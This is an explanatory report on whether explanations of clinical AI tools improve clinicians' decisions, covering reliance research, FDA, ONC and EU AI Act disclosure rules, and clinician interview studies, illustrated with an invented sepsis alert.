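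They also describe a reader whom a typical explanation can't help at all. This person doesn't know how the readings relate to the disease or how often the model is right, and so can't judge either the prediction or the reasons for it. To help this reader, the explanation would have to include something like the probability that the prediction is correct. Many clinicians are partly in this position, because they know a lot about sepsis but almost nothing about the model's record.

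A model's record differs from feature scores because a doctor doesn't know it and can't calculate it from one patient's readings, although the ideal agent is assumed to know it. The 5% figure comes from following up past alerts, and the estimated benefit of early antibiotics comes from clinical studies. Both are new to the doctor, and both enter the threshold calculation, the first through p and the second through B. The seizure is new even to the ideal agent if the data in X don't include it. Experiments with reliability figures and outside sources can test whether showing clinicians such information improves their decisions in practice.

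### Possible and actual gains

Guo, Ustun and Hullman propose three measures, which a researcher should estimate in order:

| Measure | Comparison | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical value | An ideal agent with the data against one who knows only base rates | The most anyone could gain from using the data well |
| Human-complementary value | An ideal agent with the data against one who sees only people's unaided decisions | How much of that gain people are missing |
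| Behavioural value | People with the explanation against people without it | What the explanation actually changes |

The first two limit how much an explanation can help. If people already use nearly all the information in the data, no explanation of those data can help them much, and an experiment should be expected to show little benefit. The same idea applies to choosing a model. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) found that people improved more over working alone when their model had more of the information they were missing.

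The paper's medical example uses MIMIC, a collection of hospital records and chest X-rays. A physician decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent, while not ordering one scores 0.5 either way. B and H are then both 0.5, so the threshold is 50%. The theoretical value was about 0.12, roughly 25% of the baseline score.

The 0.12 is what an ideal agent would gain from using the patient data instead of base rates alone, without any explanation. Given only an explanation, the same agent gained far less. Similar past cases were more informative than LIME or SHAP, but all yielded gains well below 0.12.

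The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, so the "human" decisions captured almost none of the useful information. Those decisions came from a simple rule applied to findings in the radiology reports, not from physicians, and the researchers inferred the disease, a heart problem, from two blood tests. The result more likely reflects a weakness of the rule than how radiologists decide. The utilities are also illustrative, and the value could be quite different with a threshold of 10%. When nobody agrees on the utilities, the paper suggests repeating the calculation across all possible thresholds and reporting the lowest value.

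To measure behavioural value, the researchers reanalysed two experiments outside medicine. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that most influenced the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlapped. Random words can't help a reader understand the model, so much of the gain probably had another source, perhaps that any explanation, even a meaningless one, makes people more willing to follow the AI.

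### More acceptance or better discrimination

Being more willing to follow an AI can improve clinicians' results without improving their judgement. Suppose an AI system gives advice on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right in 80. Clinicians accept 70% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. Because each case has only two possible answers, clinicians who reject wrong advice get the case right. They therefore get 56 cases right by accepting right advice and 12 by rejecting wrong advice, for a total of 68.

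If an added explanation makes the advice more persuasive, so that the clinicians accept 80% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice, they get 74 cases right. An experimenter would report a gain of six points, but the gap between the two acceptance rates is still 30 points, so the clinicians are no better at telling good advice from bad.

| Correct decisions per 100 cases | AI right in 80 | AI right in 40 |
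|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 + 12 = 68 | 28 + 36 = 64 |
| Explanation raises acceptance of all advice by 10 points | 64 + 10 = 74 | 32 + 30 = 62 |
| Explanation raises acceptance of right advice by 10 points and lowers acceptance of wrong advice by 10 | 64 + 14 = 78 | 32 + 42 = 74 |

In each sum, the first number is right advice accepted and the second is wrong advice rejected. With the weaker AI, the persuasive explanation makes decisions worse, from 64 correct to 62. Raising acceptance of both right and wrong advice by 10 points changes the score by 10 × (share of advice that is right − share that is wrong), which is +6 for the first system and −2 for the second, so persuasion helps whenever the AI is right more than half the time. An explanation that helps clinicians tell right advice from wrong improves decisions with both systems.

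Overall accuracy alone can't distinguish the two effects. Researchers need to report acceptance rates separately for right and wrong advice, and preferably include enough wrong advice to measure its acceptance rate properly.

How often people follow an AI's advice is not enough to tell whether extra information improves their decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and users who follow it two-thirds of the time. These users get every decision right if they override the AI only when it is wrong, but just a third right if they override it only when it is right.

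In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) turn this into two measures. They define reliance as how often a person follows the AI when their own first answer was different. They then compare the person with an ideal agent who follows the AI equally often but chooses the best cases in which to do so. The person's shortfall against this agent is the discrimination loss. Any further gain the ideal agent could make by following the AI more or less often is the reliance loss.

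The two losses need different remedies. A doctor who wrongly believes the AI is right 95% of the time may only need to know its accuracy on test cases. A doctor who knows the overall accuracy but can't tell which cases are doubtful needs information about the specific case, or more reason to look closely. The measures also account for the stakes, so a doctor who follows the AI when their own judgment was equally likely to be right adds almost nothing to the measured loss.

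Outcomes are a poor guide to whether a doctor should have followed a sepsis alert, since antibiotics can be the sensible choice for a patient who turns out not to have sepsis. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, similarly object that the usual definition of appropriate reliance can only be applied after the outcome is known. They imagine two identical loan applications with identical AI advice, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. By that definition, following the advice was appropriate for one and inappropriate for the other. They prefer to ask whether the person relied on the AI when it could be expected to do better than that person would. When a doctor decides whether to treat, the equivalent question is whether the decision was on the right side of the treatment threshold, given what the doctor could have known.

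*Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations increased acceptance of right and wrong recommendations alike, without making people and AI together any more accurate. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) highlights a large 2025 experiment that found the same pattern, but people in it relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or noticed inconsistencies in the explanation. The review distinguishes features that make an answer easier to check from those that only make it seem more authoritative.

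### The cost of checking

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and they think this explains most of the conflicting results. In their example, an AI claims that there is a way through a maze. If it gives only that answer, you can check it only by solving the maze yourself, so the AI has saved you no work. If it also draws the route, you can follow the line and quickly see whether it crosses a wall.

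Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from published experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer and whether people with the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone. People with the AI met that standard in all five tasks with verifiable explanations. They also met it in three others, but did so even without the explanations. They did not meet it in the remaining 21, including the only clinical task, treating sepsis with the help of feature scores. The split is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results were known, and "verifiable" is loose enough that this could have affected the sorting. Beating the AI alone is also a demanding standard, and a hospital might be content with doctors who do better than they did before.

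Feature scores rarely let anyone verify an answer, and Fok and Weld explain why. An AI can be wrong for a plausible reason, as in the seizure case. It can also be right for a bad reason, and a doctor who spots the bad reason still has to work out the diagnosis from scratch.

Unlike a maze solution, a diagnosis of sepsis in a patient with a 12% risk can't be verified through any explanation, because the available facts don't settle it. The doctor can verify narrower facts, such as when the nurse drew the blood, whether the reading is correct, and whether the patient has had a seizure. A recommendation is also a claim that one option is better than the others. In another of Fok and Weld's maze examples, the AI names the nearest of three exits and draws the route to it. You can confirm that the route is open, but you would need to see the routes to all three exits to confirm that it is the shortest.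 Fok and Weld offer this as a conjecture, but the parallel with treatment is close. A doctor who is given reasons for starting antibiotics now can't use them to check that this is better than waiting an hour for a new lactate.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman argue that explanations don't have to be verifiable to help. Information that doesn't confirm the answer can still be useful if it leads people to make better use of what they already know, and they give the example of a warning that the model is unreliable. The sepsis case supports their argument. The 5% figure doesn't verify anything about this patient, but it reverses the decision for a doctor who knows about the seizure. Verifiability is still probably the most dependable way for an explanation to help.

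Checking also has to be worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the ease of accepting the AI's answer. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, which would explain why people didn't check. If an explanation makes checking much easier than doing the task alone, overreliance should fall.

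In five studies, 731 online workers had to find the true exit of a maze from four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people got right on their own in a pilot. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, and the route passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

The highlighted route made no measurable difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes. In the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, it reduced overreliance, and accuracy also rose in an exploratory analysis. The effect depended on how the route was presented. When the researchers wrote it out in words ("left, up, right…"), people overrelied about as much as those with no explanation. When they coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall, none of the participants followed the wrong advice, though only 15 people saw that version. People also overrelied less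 when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

These results are good evidence that overreliance changes with effort and reward. They are weaker evidence about clinical explanations, because the researchers gave every wrong route a flaw that anyone could spot without special knowledge, and a false sepsis alert has no such flaw.

In the example with 100 patients, knowing about recent seizures was worth 0.1 units per patient, where one unit is the harm of a needless course of antibiotics. On the ward, checking for a seizure is therefore worthwhile if the burden of checking is less than 0.1 units. A busy doctor may reasonably skip the check if it means reading through six hours of nursing notes for every alert. If the screen shows the time of the blood draw next to any seizure recorded around then, the check takes a few seconds.

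## What US and EU rules say a clinician must be shown

Software developers decide what a doctor can check in a few seconds, and US and EU regulators have tried to influence those decisions. Their rules are good evidence of what officials think a clinician needs to know to act on a recommendation. But they don't establish that this information improves clinicians' decisions, because an agency can ask for information whose effect nobody has tested.

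### The US exemption from device regulation

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which US law defines broadly enough to include much of the software that advises clinicians. In 2016, Congress excluded some of this software from the definition by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. To be excluded, software must meet four criteria. The fourth is that it must let a health professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them.

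FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The current version, dated 29 January, makes only a minor correction to the 6 January version. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may comply with the law in other ways.

| Criterion | What the software may or must do | The invented sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It must not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment | Passes if it uses occasional readings, fails if the breathing rate comes from continuous monitoring |
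| 2 | It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Passes on the same condition |
| 3 | It supports a health professional's judgement with recommendations, without replacing or directing that judgement | Fails, because it gives a specific diagnostic output |
| 4 | It lets the professional review the basis of the recommendations | Fails, because the decision is time-critical |

The last two verdicts come from the agency itself. Its list of software that still counts as a device includes an alert that analyses patient information to detect "a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis".

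Because software has to meet all four criteria, a good explanation can't make up for failing one of the others. A program that analyses chest X-rays fails Criterion 1 and remains a device even if it comes with a heatmap, a full validation study and a plain account of its method. The FDA interprets analysis broadly, to include enhancing an image or measuring something in it. Software that works from the radiologist's written report can qualify, because a report is medical information. Similarly, the agency treats a single blood glucose result as medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern.

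The FDA applies Criterion 3 less strictly than its wording suggests. It prefers a list of options to a single answer, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. An alert that tells the doctor to consider sepsis is still regulated, even though software that helps choose the antibiotic can in practice avoid regulation.

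### What Criterion 4 asks for

A clinician should be able to find out what the tool is for, who should use it and for which patients. A model built for general wards can be wrong for intensive care, and a doctor who doesn't know the intended population can't spot the mismatch.

The FDA also says the software or its labelling should identify the medical information the software needs as input, and explain in plain language how to obtain each input, why it is relevant and how good the data must be. On the invented ward, if the labelling required a lactate result less than three hours old, clinicians could spot a problem with the alert even if nobody remembered the seizure.

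A summary of the method is enough, but it should identify the source of the recommendations, such as a meta-analysis of clinical studies, a panel of experts, a statistical model or machine learning, in as much detail as suits the user. The agency expects this even if the software is complex or proprietary. The description of the data behind the method should let clinicians judge whether the patients in the data resemble their own, for instance by disease, sex, ethnicity and place of treatment. It should also show whether the developer followed good practice, such as testing the model on data that were not used to build it.

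The FDA also wants validation results reported in enough detail for clinicians to judge how the software might perform on their own patients. That includes naming any groups in which its performance is untested or varies widely. The Epic sepsis alerts, which were right twice as often in Oregon as in Michigan, show why a single overall figure would not be enough.

These items describe the tool and are the same for every patient, so they can go in a manual. The remaining item is the information the software has and lacks about this patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected input values, and it has to appear in the output itself. In the sepsis case, this item is the most likely to change what the doctor does.

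Model explanations are a small part of the list. The FDA believes that clinicians understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. In one of the FDA's examples of failure, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but doesn't show which variables most influenced the suggestion. Feature scores could fix that fault but not the other two. The clinician also can't tell what information the software took from the record, or whether its results would hold for other patients. The developer gives the number of cases but not how they were spread across sites, ethnic groups or levels of breast density.

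Of the five questions in a basis for action, the list covers those about data and reliability well. It covers outside evidence when the recommendations rest on guidelines or studies. It covers alternatives only through the preference for lists of options under Criterion 3. It does not include what new finding would change the recommendation, or how likely a disease must be before treatment is worthwhile.

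A developer who included everything could fill several pages. The FDA therefore advises developers to avoid information overload by prioritizing "the most decision-relevant information" and making further detail available as needed. It doesn't say how to decide what is most relevant, though it notes that some developers may need to test their designs on users. A simple rule from decision theory is to start with whatever could change the doctor's action. For the sepsis patient, the age of the lactate result and the record of similar alerts after a seizure would come first, well before any description of machine learning.

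### Examples that pass and fail

The guidance describes three products that meet Criterion 4. One applies practice guidelines to list treatments for end-stage kidney disease. It names the guidelines, shows how the patient's details match their criteria, and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. A doctor who doubts the list can check it against the guidelines.

Another tool ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by the outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies. The clinician can see why the drugs are in that order and which studies best match the patient, and can open the full study reports. A short summary describes the strength of each study, with details such as the number of patients and whether the researchers assigned treatments at random. The software also shows the drug labels' warnings and contraindications. The FDA contrasts this with a tool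 that ranks depression treatments in much the same way and clearly identifies its inputs, but fails because it provides neither the full reports nor the best-matching studies.

The third product that passes suggests follow-up, such as a chest scan or a breathing test, for a patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways), based on the patient's age and average daily steps. It compares the patient with similar people in its database, gives the date of the measurement, and lists limitations such as days with no step count or large swings from day to day. This is a good model for the sepsis display because it puts the weaknesses of the data next to the recommendation.

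All three are easier to check than most machine learning models, because a guideline or a clinical trial exists outside the software and any doctor understands a step count. Among the examples that depend on Criterion 4, only the mammogram tool expressly involves an algorithm trained on patient cases, and it fails. The guidance shows clearly what such a tool should not leave out, but has no worked example of one that meets the criterion.

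### Urgent decisions

In the FDA's view, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet Criterion 4 no matter how much it discloses, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The agency's concern is automation bias, which it expects to increase when a situation calls for urgent action. This argument is plausible, but the only source the FDA cites for it is a 2004 aeronautics conference paper on time-critical decision support, which is weak support for a rule about hospital software.

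Whether the FDA enforces its device rules can depend solely on how far ahead the software predicts. The FDA does not intend to enforce them for software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA will oversee it as a device.

Doctors still need explanations from urgent tools. Even a doctor with only one minute can use a detail such as when blood was drawn. The agency's position is that an explanation can't replace device regulation if nobody has time to read it. The result is awkward for doctors on the ward, because the detailed list of what to show applies to tools that leave time for reflection, and the guidance does not set out what a regulated sepsis alert has to display.

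### Two displays of the sepsis alert

Suppose the hospital can choose between two screens for the invented patient. The first gives the recommendation and the feature scores:

| Sepsis risk 12% (ward average 4%): give antibiotics | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Lactate | +5 |
| Breathing rate | +4 |
| Age | +1 |
| Platelets | −2 |

The second presents the same alert using the FDA's items, with those most relevant to the decision at the top. It would still not qualify for the exemption, because a sepsis alert fails Criteria 3 and 4. Its figures are invented.

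| Item | What the screen shows | What the doctor can now check |
|---|---|---|
| This patient: knowns and unknowns | Lactate drawn at 08:10, six hours ago; no newer result | Whether the blood draw came just after the seizure |
| Validation results | At this hospital, 12% of alerts at this level were sepsis; after a recent seizure, 5% (10 of 200) | Whether the 12% holds for a patient like this one |
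| Required inputs and their quality | Lactate (less than three hours old), breathing rate, age, platelets | That the lactate is too old, and that the model ignores seizures |
| Intended use and population | For doctors and nurses; adults on general wards | Whether the tool is meant for this patient |
| Method | A machine learning model that estimates the risk of sepsis; it does not compare treatments | That 12% is a chance of disease, not a chance that antibiotics will help |
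| Development data | 60,000 stays at three other hospitals; separate patients used for testing | Whether those patients resemble the ones on this ward |

From the first screen, the doctor can confirm that the lactate and breathing rate are high. The doctor can act at once on the doubts raised by the top three rows of the second screen. The lactate result is old, which is a reason to repeat the test, and the 5% figure is below the 10% treatment threshold worked out earlier.

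The screen should show the number of alerts as well as the percentage that were sepsis. If 10 of 200 alerts were sepsis, the rate is 5%, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 9%, all of it below the threshold. If the hospital had seen only 20 alerts and one had been sepsis, the rate would still be 5%, but the interval would run from almost zero to about 25%, so the doctor should put much less weight on the rate.

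Most hospitals will not have measured how well an alert performs after a seizure. If someone had considered seizures, the FDA item would then call for a statement that the model is untested in such patients. Otherwise, the doctor would have to rely on the list of inputs.

The second screen still leaves out two parts of a basis for action. It doesn't present a repeat lactate test as an alternative to immediate antibiotics, or explain that a normal result would weaken the case for treatment. A developer could follow every item on the list and still omit both. The screen also takes longer to read, so the lower three rows would be better behind a link. Experiments are needed to test whether any of these items help clinicians make better decisions.

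### The US label for predictive tools

A separate US rule, known as HTI-1, required something close to the lower rows of that table. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic health record software, published the rule in January 2024, revising its certification criterion for decision support (ONC, 2024). HHS (2023), the health department that includes ONC, said the rule would give clinical users a consistent set of information for judging whether an algorithm was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. The rule had a wide reach because certified software supported care at more than 96% of US hospitals.

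From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises them. They covered the tool's purpose, which patients it suited, its training data, its known risks, and how it had performed in its developer's tests. They also covered who had funded the tool and how it would be maintained and monitored, both of which were missing from the FDA's list. People often called this disclosure a model card or a nutrition label.

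The office then proposed a new rule, HTI-5, described in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The rule would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and all of the model card requirements. The law firm Reed Smith reported that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility.

HTI-5 is now final. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the office removed 14 criteria instead of 34 but still abolished the model cards. It also dropped developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the government's auditor, gives 28 December 2026 as the rule's effective date, with a few provisions following on 1 January 2027. The health department expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, so that figure doesn't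 show what the model cards cost.

According to Nonalgorithmic, the office argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters said the cards' real readers were the hospital teams that buy, approve and monitor these tools.

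The office's point about use is serious, and the sepsis case suggests a reason for it. The source attributes describe the tool, so a doctor who opened the card for this patient would find the same text as for any other patient, and nothing about this patient's lactate result being six hours old. That is a reason not to rely on the card at the bedside, but the information may still be useful to a committee deciding whether to buy the tool, which needs to know about the tool in general.

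Nonalgorithmic notes that many decision support tools fall outside the FDA's device review, and concludes that the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal minimum standard for them. That is slightly too strong for tools that depend on the clinical decision support exemption, which must satisfy Criterion 4 to stay exempt. But Criterion 4 is a weak safeguard because, without device review, the developer usually judges whether the explanation is good enough.

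### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

In the United States, a developer can avoid device regulation by showing clinicians the basis of a recommendation. The EU's AI Act requires developers to provide information because their system is regulated as high-risk, even if it is used for urgent decisions.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it, such as a hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and how that was measured, the foreseeable circumstances in which using it could put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, and the measures for human oversight. The instructions must cover some other information only where it is relevant, including performance for particular groups of people, the required input data, and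 any functions that help explain the output. Article 13 therefore does not require a model explanation, such as feature scores, in every case.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias. The FDA recognised the same danger but responded by keeping urgent software under device regulation, whereas the AI Act expects the person in charge to be on guard. Being on guard is of little use, though, unless a doctor has information for checking an alert and deciding whether to override it.

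A hospital could receive everything that Article 13 requires in a manual while the doctor on the ward saw only the four feature scores. Article 14 is a better basis for demanding the second screen, since nobody can interpret a 12% risk correctly without knowing that it rests on an old lactate result. But Article 14 doesn't mention the age of a particular patient's data or missing values, which the FDA's list covers at least in part. How regulators interpret "correctly" will determine how much must appear on the screen. Duties to give reasons to the person affected, under Article 86 of the Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, are separate.

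None of this applies to high-risk medical software yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for the rules on high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14:

| Kind of high-risk system | Medical example | Articles 13 and 14 apply from |
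|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act | Software that triages emergency patients | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems embedded in products under other EU safety laws | Diagnostic software that needs outside assessment as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

A sepsis model would normally fall under the later date. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also has a mechanism for relieving particular sectors of some duties, so a developer should check whether that mechanism affects medical devices before planning for 2028.

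For at least the next year and a half, a sepsis alert will be subject to medical device law in both the US and the EU, but neither the US label nor the two EU articles will apply to it. Nonalgorithmic advises US hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again whenever the developer updates the model. A hospital that wants the second screen would also need to add the patient-specific items, because the 31 attributes don't include them.

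## What clinicians say they need

Officials wrote the lists in those rules, and clinicians might have written different ones. For years, researchers have been asking clinicians what they need. In 2019, Sana Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians about explanations of machine learning, and Carrie Cai and colleagues found that pathologists wanted to know about a diagnostic tool's tendencies and training data. Recent studies go into more detail, often by showing clinicians a prototype, but they are still small, and none of the interview studies below had more than 16 participants.

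### How to use an output

Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The experts had developed or introduced AI in healthcare, and all the clinicians had come across AI tools at work. Participants first described what information clinicians should ideally receive. The interviewer then showed them three ways of documenting the same model: a Model Card, which developers write mainly for each other; a Model Facts label, which is designed for clinicians; and TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for academic papers. Participants saw strengths in each but thought none was sufficient alone.

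Most of them wanted clinicians to be able to compare their own patient with the patients in the training data. To do that, clinicians need to know where the data came from, how many patients they cover and whom the developers left out. As an example of what can go wrong otherwise, Mingels and colleagues cite INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have completed curative treatment. Another team used it to guide the choice of initial treatment, and it gave inadequate recommendations.

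Participants also found the AUC (another name for the AUROC) hard to interpret. It is a poor guide to action even for those who understand it, because the doctor on the invented ward can't work out from an AUC of 0.80 how often a 12% alert is right. Participants asked for performance figures with a clinical meaning and warnings specific enough to prevent misuse. They wanted all this in the software they already use, with the technical detail optional.

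Later the same year, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues reanalysed the same 16 interviews in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (2026). Clinicians stressed how to use an output and act on it within their normal work, while the AI experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance metrics. If developers write the documentation, they will tend to cover what the experts focused on.

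Mingels and colleagues also question their first study's assumption that clinicians will use AI safely once they have enough good information. The clinicians learned about tools partly by experimenting with them. They largely left questions of trust and accountability to their institutions, yet reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors, which a better label would not provide.

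The wish for help with acting was even stronger among staff at an HIV clinic in South Carolina. *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 of them, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists and social workers. Participants thought aloud while exploring a mock-up with three hypothetical patients, then completed a survey and an interview. The mock-up gave each patient's risk of viral failure, meaning that treatment no longer controls the virus, and used LIME to show which factors had influenced the prediction. The risk levels were illustrative because the model was not running.

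One participant saw little use in a risk score because the patient's viral load already gave the same information. "I need something to intervene on," the participant said. Others hoped to learn from the explanation where to intervene. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from lack of transportation, they would work on that first. Another said that if the explanation attributed 15 percentage points of the risk to homelessness, they would ask a social worker to look for housing.

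Finding housing for a homeless patient is a good idea, but the score is not a good reason to do it. The participants asked for causal advice, which feature scores can't supply, as Carriero and colleagues showed with simulated kidney patients. A developer who took the request literally and added a percentage to every factor would mislead clinicians.

Their other requests are easier to meet. The mock-up numbered the patients' visits instead of dating them, and one participant couldn't work out what the numbers meant. Another saw an entry for injection drug use and wanted to know when staff had collected that information, since they may not ask about it at every visit. As with the six-hour-old lactate, the display didn't show how old the information was. Staff also wanted the model to include housing, money, insurance and family support, which they already use to judge whether a patient will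 be able to keep taking the medicine.

### Accuracy and conflicting explanations

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses who work in intensive care in Australia. Eleven had used decision support that wasn't driven by AI, and the other three still charted observations on paper. The researchers showed them a prototype based on a real model that warns up to eight hours before a patient's condition would set off the hospital's early warning system.

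For each of two patients, the screen listed the top three factors behind the alert according to each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that actually triggered the alarm, which the second method didn't list. For the other patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

These conflicts worried few participants, provided the alerts were accurate. Six of the 14 said they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and three said differing explanations could lead to the same decision. One senior nurse would take any alert seriously and find out what was wrong with the patient, even if the explanation was poor.

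That is sensible when the alert only sends someone to the bedside, because the visit takes little time and the nurse makes a fresh assessment. The same tolerance would be riskier if the alert recommended a drug. Rahman and colleagues also chose only cases in which the prediction was right, so participants never had to decide whether a strange explanation was a sign of a false alarm. Their answers show that they would not discard a correct alert because of a bad explanation, but not what they would do with a wrong alert and a good explanation, which is the more dangerous combination.

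Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when clinicians are new to a tool and less as they become familiar with it. Eleven participants linked their trust to repeated use, consistent performance or seeing how patients fared. The conclusion is plausible, but none of the participants had used an AI-driven tool, so it rests on their predictions about their own behaviour.

*Towards HCXAI* (Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, 2026), a Spanish study based on 41 questionnaires and interviews with six health professionals, also puts accuracy first. Respondents ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in their trust. They still consistently asked for explanations, but to support their own work rather than as the main reason to trust a system. One of the Australian doctors said it would be persuasive to see proof that the system did better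 than clinicians in a similar hospital with similar electronic systems. That condition is reasonable, given how much the Epic sepsis alerts varied between Michigan and Oregon.

### Uncertainty and missing information

Clinicians also want to know how sure the model is about a particular patient. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five psychologists from the nine-person screening team of a Danish online clinic. The psychologists tried a model that uses questionnaire answers to suggest treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. For each treatment, the screen showed a violin plot, whose position gives the probability and whose spread gives the model's uncertainty. The factors for and against the suggestion appeared below the plot.

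The psychologists often mixed up the words "confidence" and "uncertainty" but read the shapes correctly. One said that if the shapes for two treatments overlapped too much, the team should review the case. The uncertainty is useful because it gives the screener a reason to handle such cases differently.

In one case, the explanation helped by drawing attention to an answer that several psychologists had overlooked. The invented patient was afraid of bridges and heights but had low totals on all the questionnaires, and the psychologists found the case hard to assess. The model suggested treatment for a specific phobia, mainly because the patient had answered yes when asked about having one. The psychologists could confirm that answer in the record, so they didn't need to understand the model to benefit from the explanation.

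All five considered it a serious limitation that the model used only questionnaire scores and background details, and not what applicants wrote about themselves. The screeners normally read this writing, which can reveal that the clinic's treatment is unsuitable. They also wanted to be sure the system would consider suicide risk. They were willing to let the model send clear cases on to an interview, but not to let it make a diagnosis or turn people away. An Australian intensive care doctor similarly would trust AI to list which patients to see first, but not to choose drugs or doses.

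### The recurring requests

The same requests come up in different countries and specialties. The last column applies them to the invented sepsis patient.

| What clinicians ask for | Who raised it | In the sepsis case |
|---|---|---|
| What to do with the output | Mingels, Wu | Whether to repeat the lactate before giving antibiotics |
| Which patients the model learned from and suits | Mingels | Whether it covers adults on general wards |
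| Performance in similar patients and hospitals | Mingels, Rahman, Kelly, Cadena-Yanez | How often a 12% alert is right here |
| Uncertainty about this prediction | Mingels, Rahman, Kelly | How wide the range around 12% is |
| Dates and trends | Rahman, Wu | That the lactate is six hours old, and whether it is rising |
| History and circumstances, including those the model lacks | Rahman, Wu, Kelly | The seizure |
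| Specific limits and warnings | Mingels, Rahman | That nobody has tested the model after seizures |
| The main reasons, in familiar clinical terms | Rahman, Wu, Kelly | High lactate and fast breathing |
| A short display with optional detail | Mingels, Rahman | The old lactate on the screen, the method behind a link |

Only the row on main reasons describes a model explanation in the usual sense. Much of the rest matches the FDA's list, but clinicians put far more weight than the FDA on what to do next. No row covers which new findings would change the recommendation. Kelly and colleagues propose a display that would help with this by letting clinicians change one input and see how the model's score changes. The idea came from the researchers, and clinicians may not think to ask for something they have never seen.

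Rahman and colleagues counted how many of their 14 participants raised each topic. Ten wanted physiological trends instead of routine facts such as length of stay, nine wanted the patient's history and other context, seven wanted explanations to be simple and optional, and six wanted to see the level of certainty or possible bias. These counts don't measure how many participants hold each preference, because the eight who didn't mention certainty or bias may want that information just as much.

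### When clinicians want no explanation

The Australian participants often considered explanations unnecessary for simple decisions, such as allocating a bed, ordering a routine blood test or giving pain relief. One nurse contrasted moving a patient to another bed with diagnosing a pneumonia that might be confused with chronic lung disease. A doctor said that an explanation that took long to read during an urgent decision would distract from the patient. For the sepsis alert, this favours a single line giving the time of the blood draw over a chart of feature scores.

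It is less clear how clinicians' needs vary with seniority. Rahman and colleagues suggest that junior clinicians benefit more from detailed explanations because they are still learning to reason clinically, and that senior ones mainly use AI to confirm what they already think. Two of the 14 participants raised this point, one of them a senior nurse speaking about junior staff. Only three participants had worked for less than ten years, so the study has little evidence from juniors themselves.

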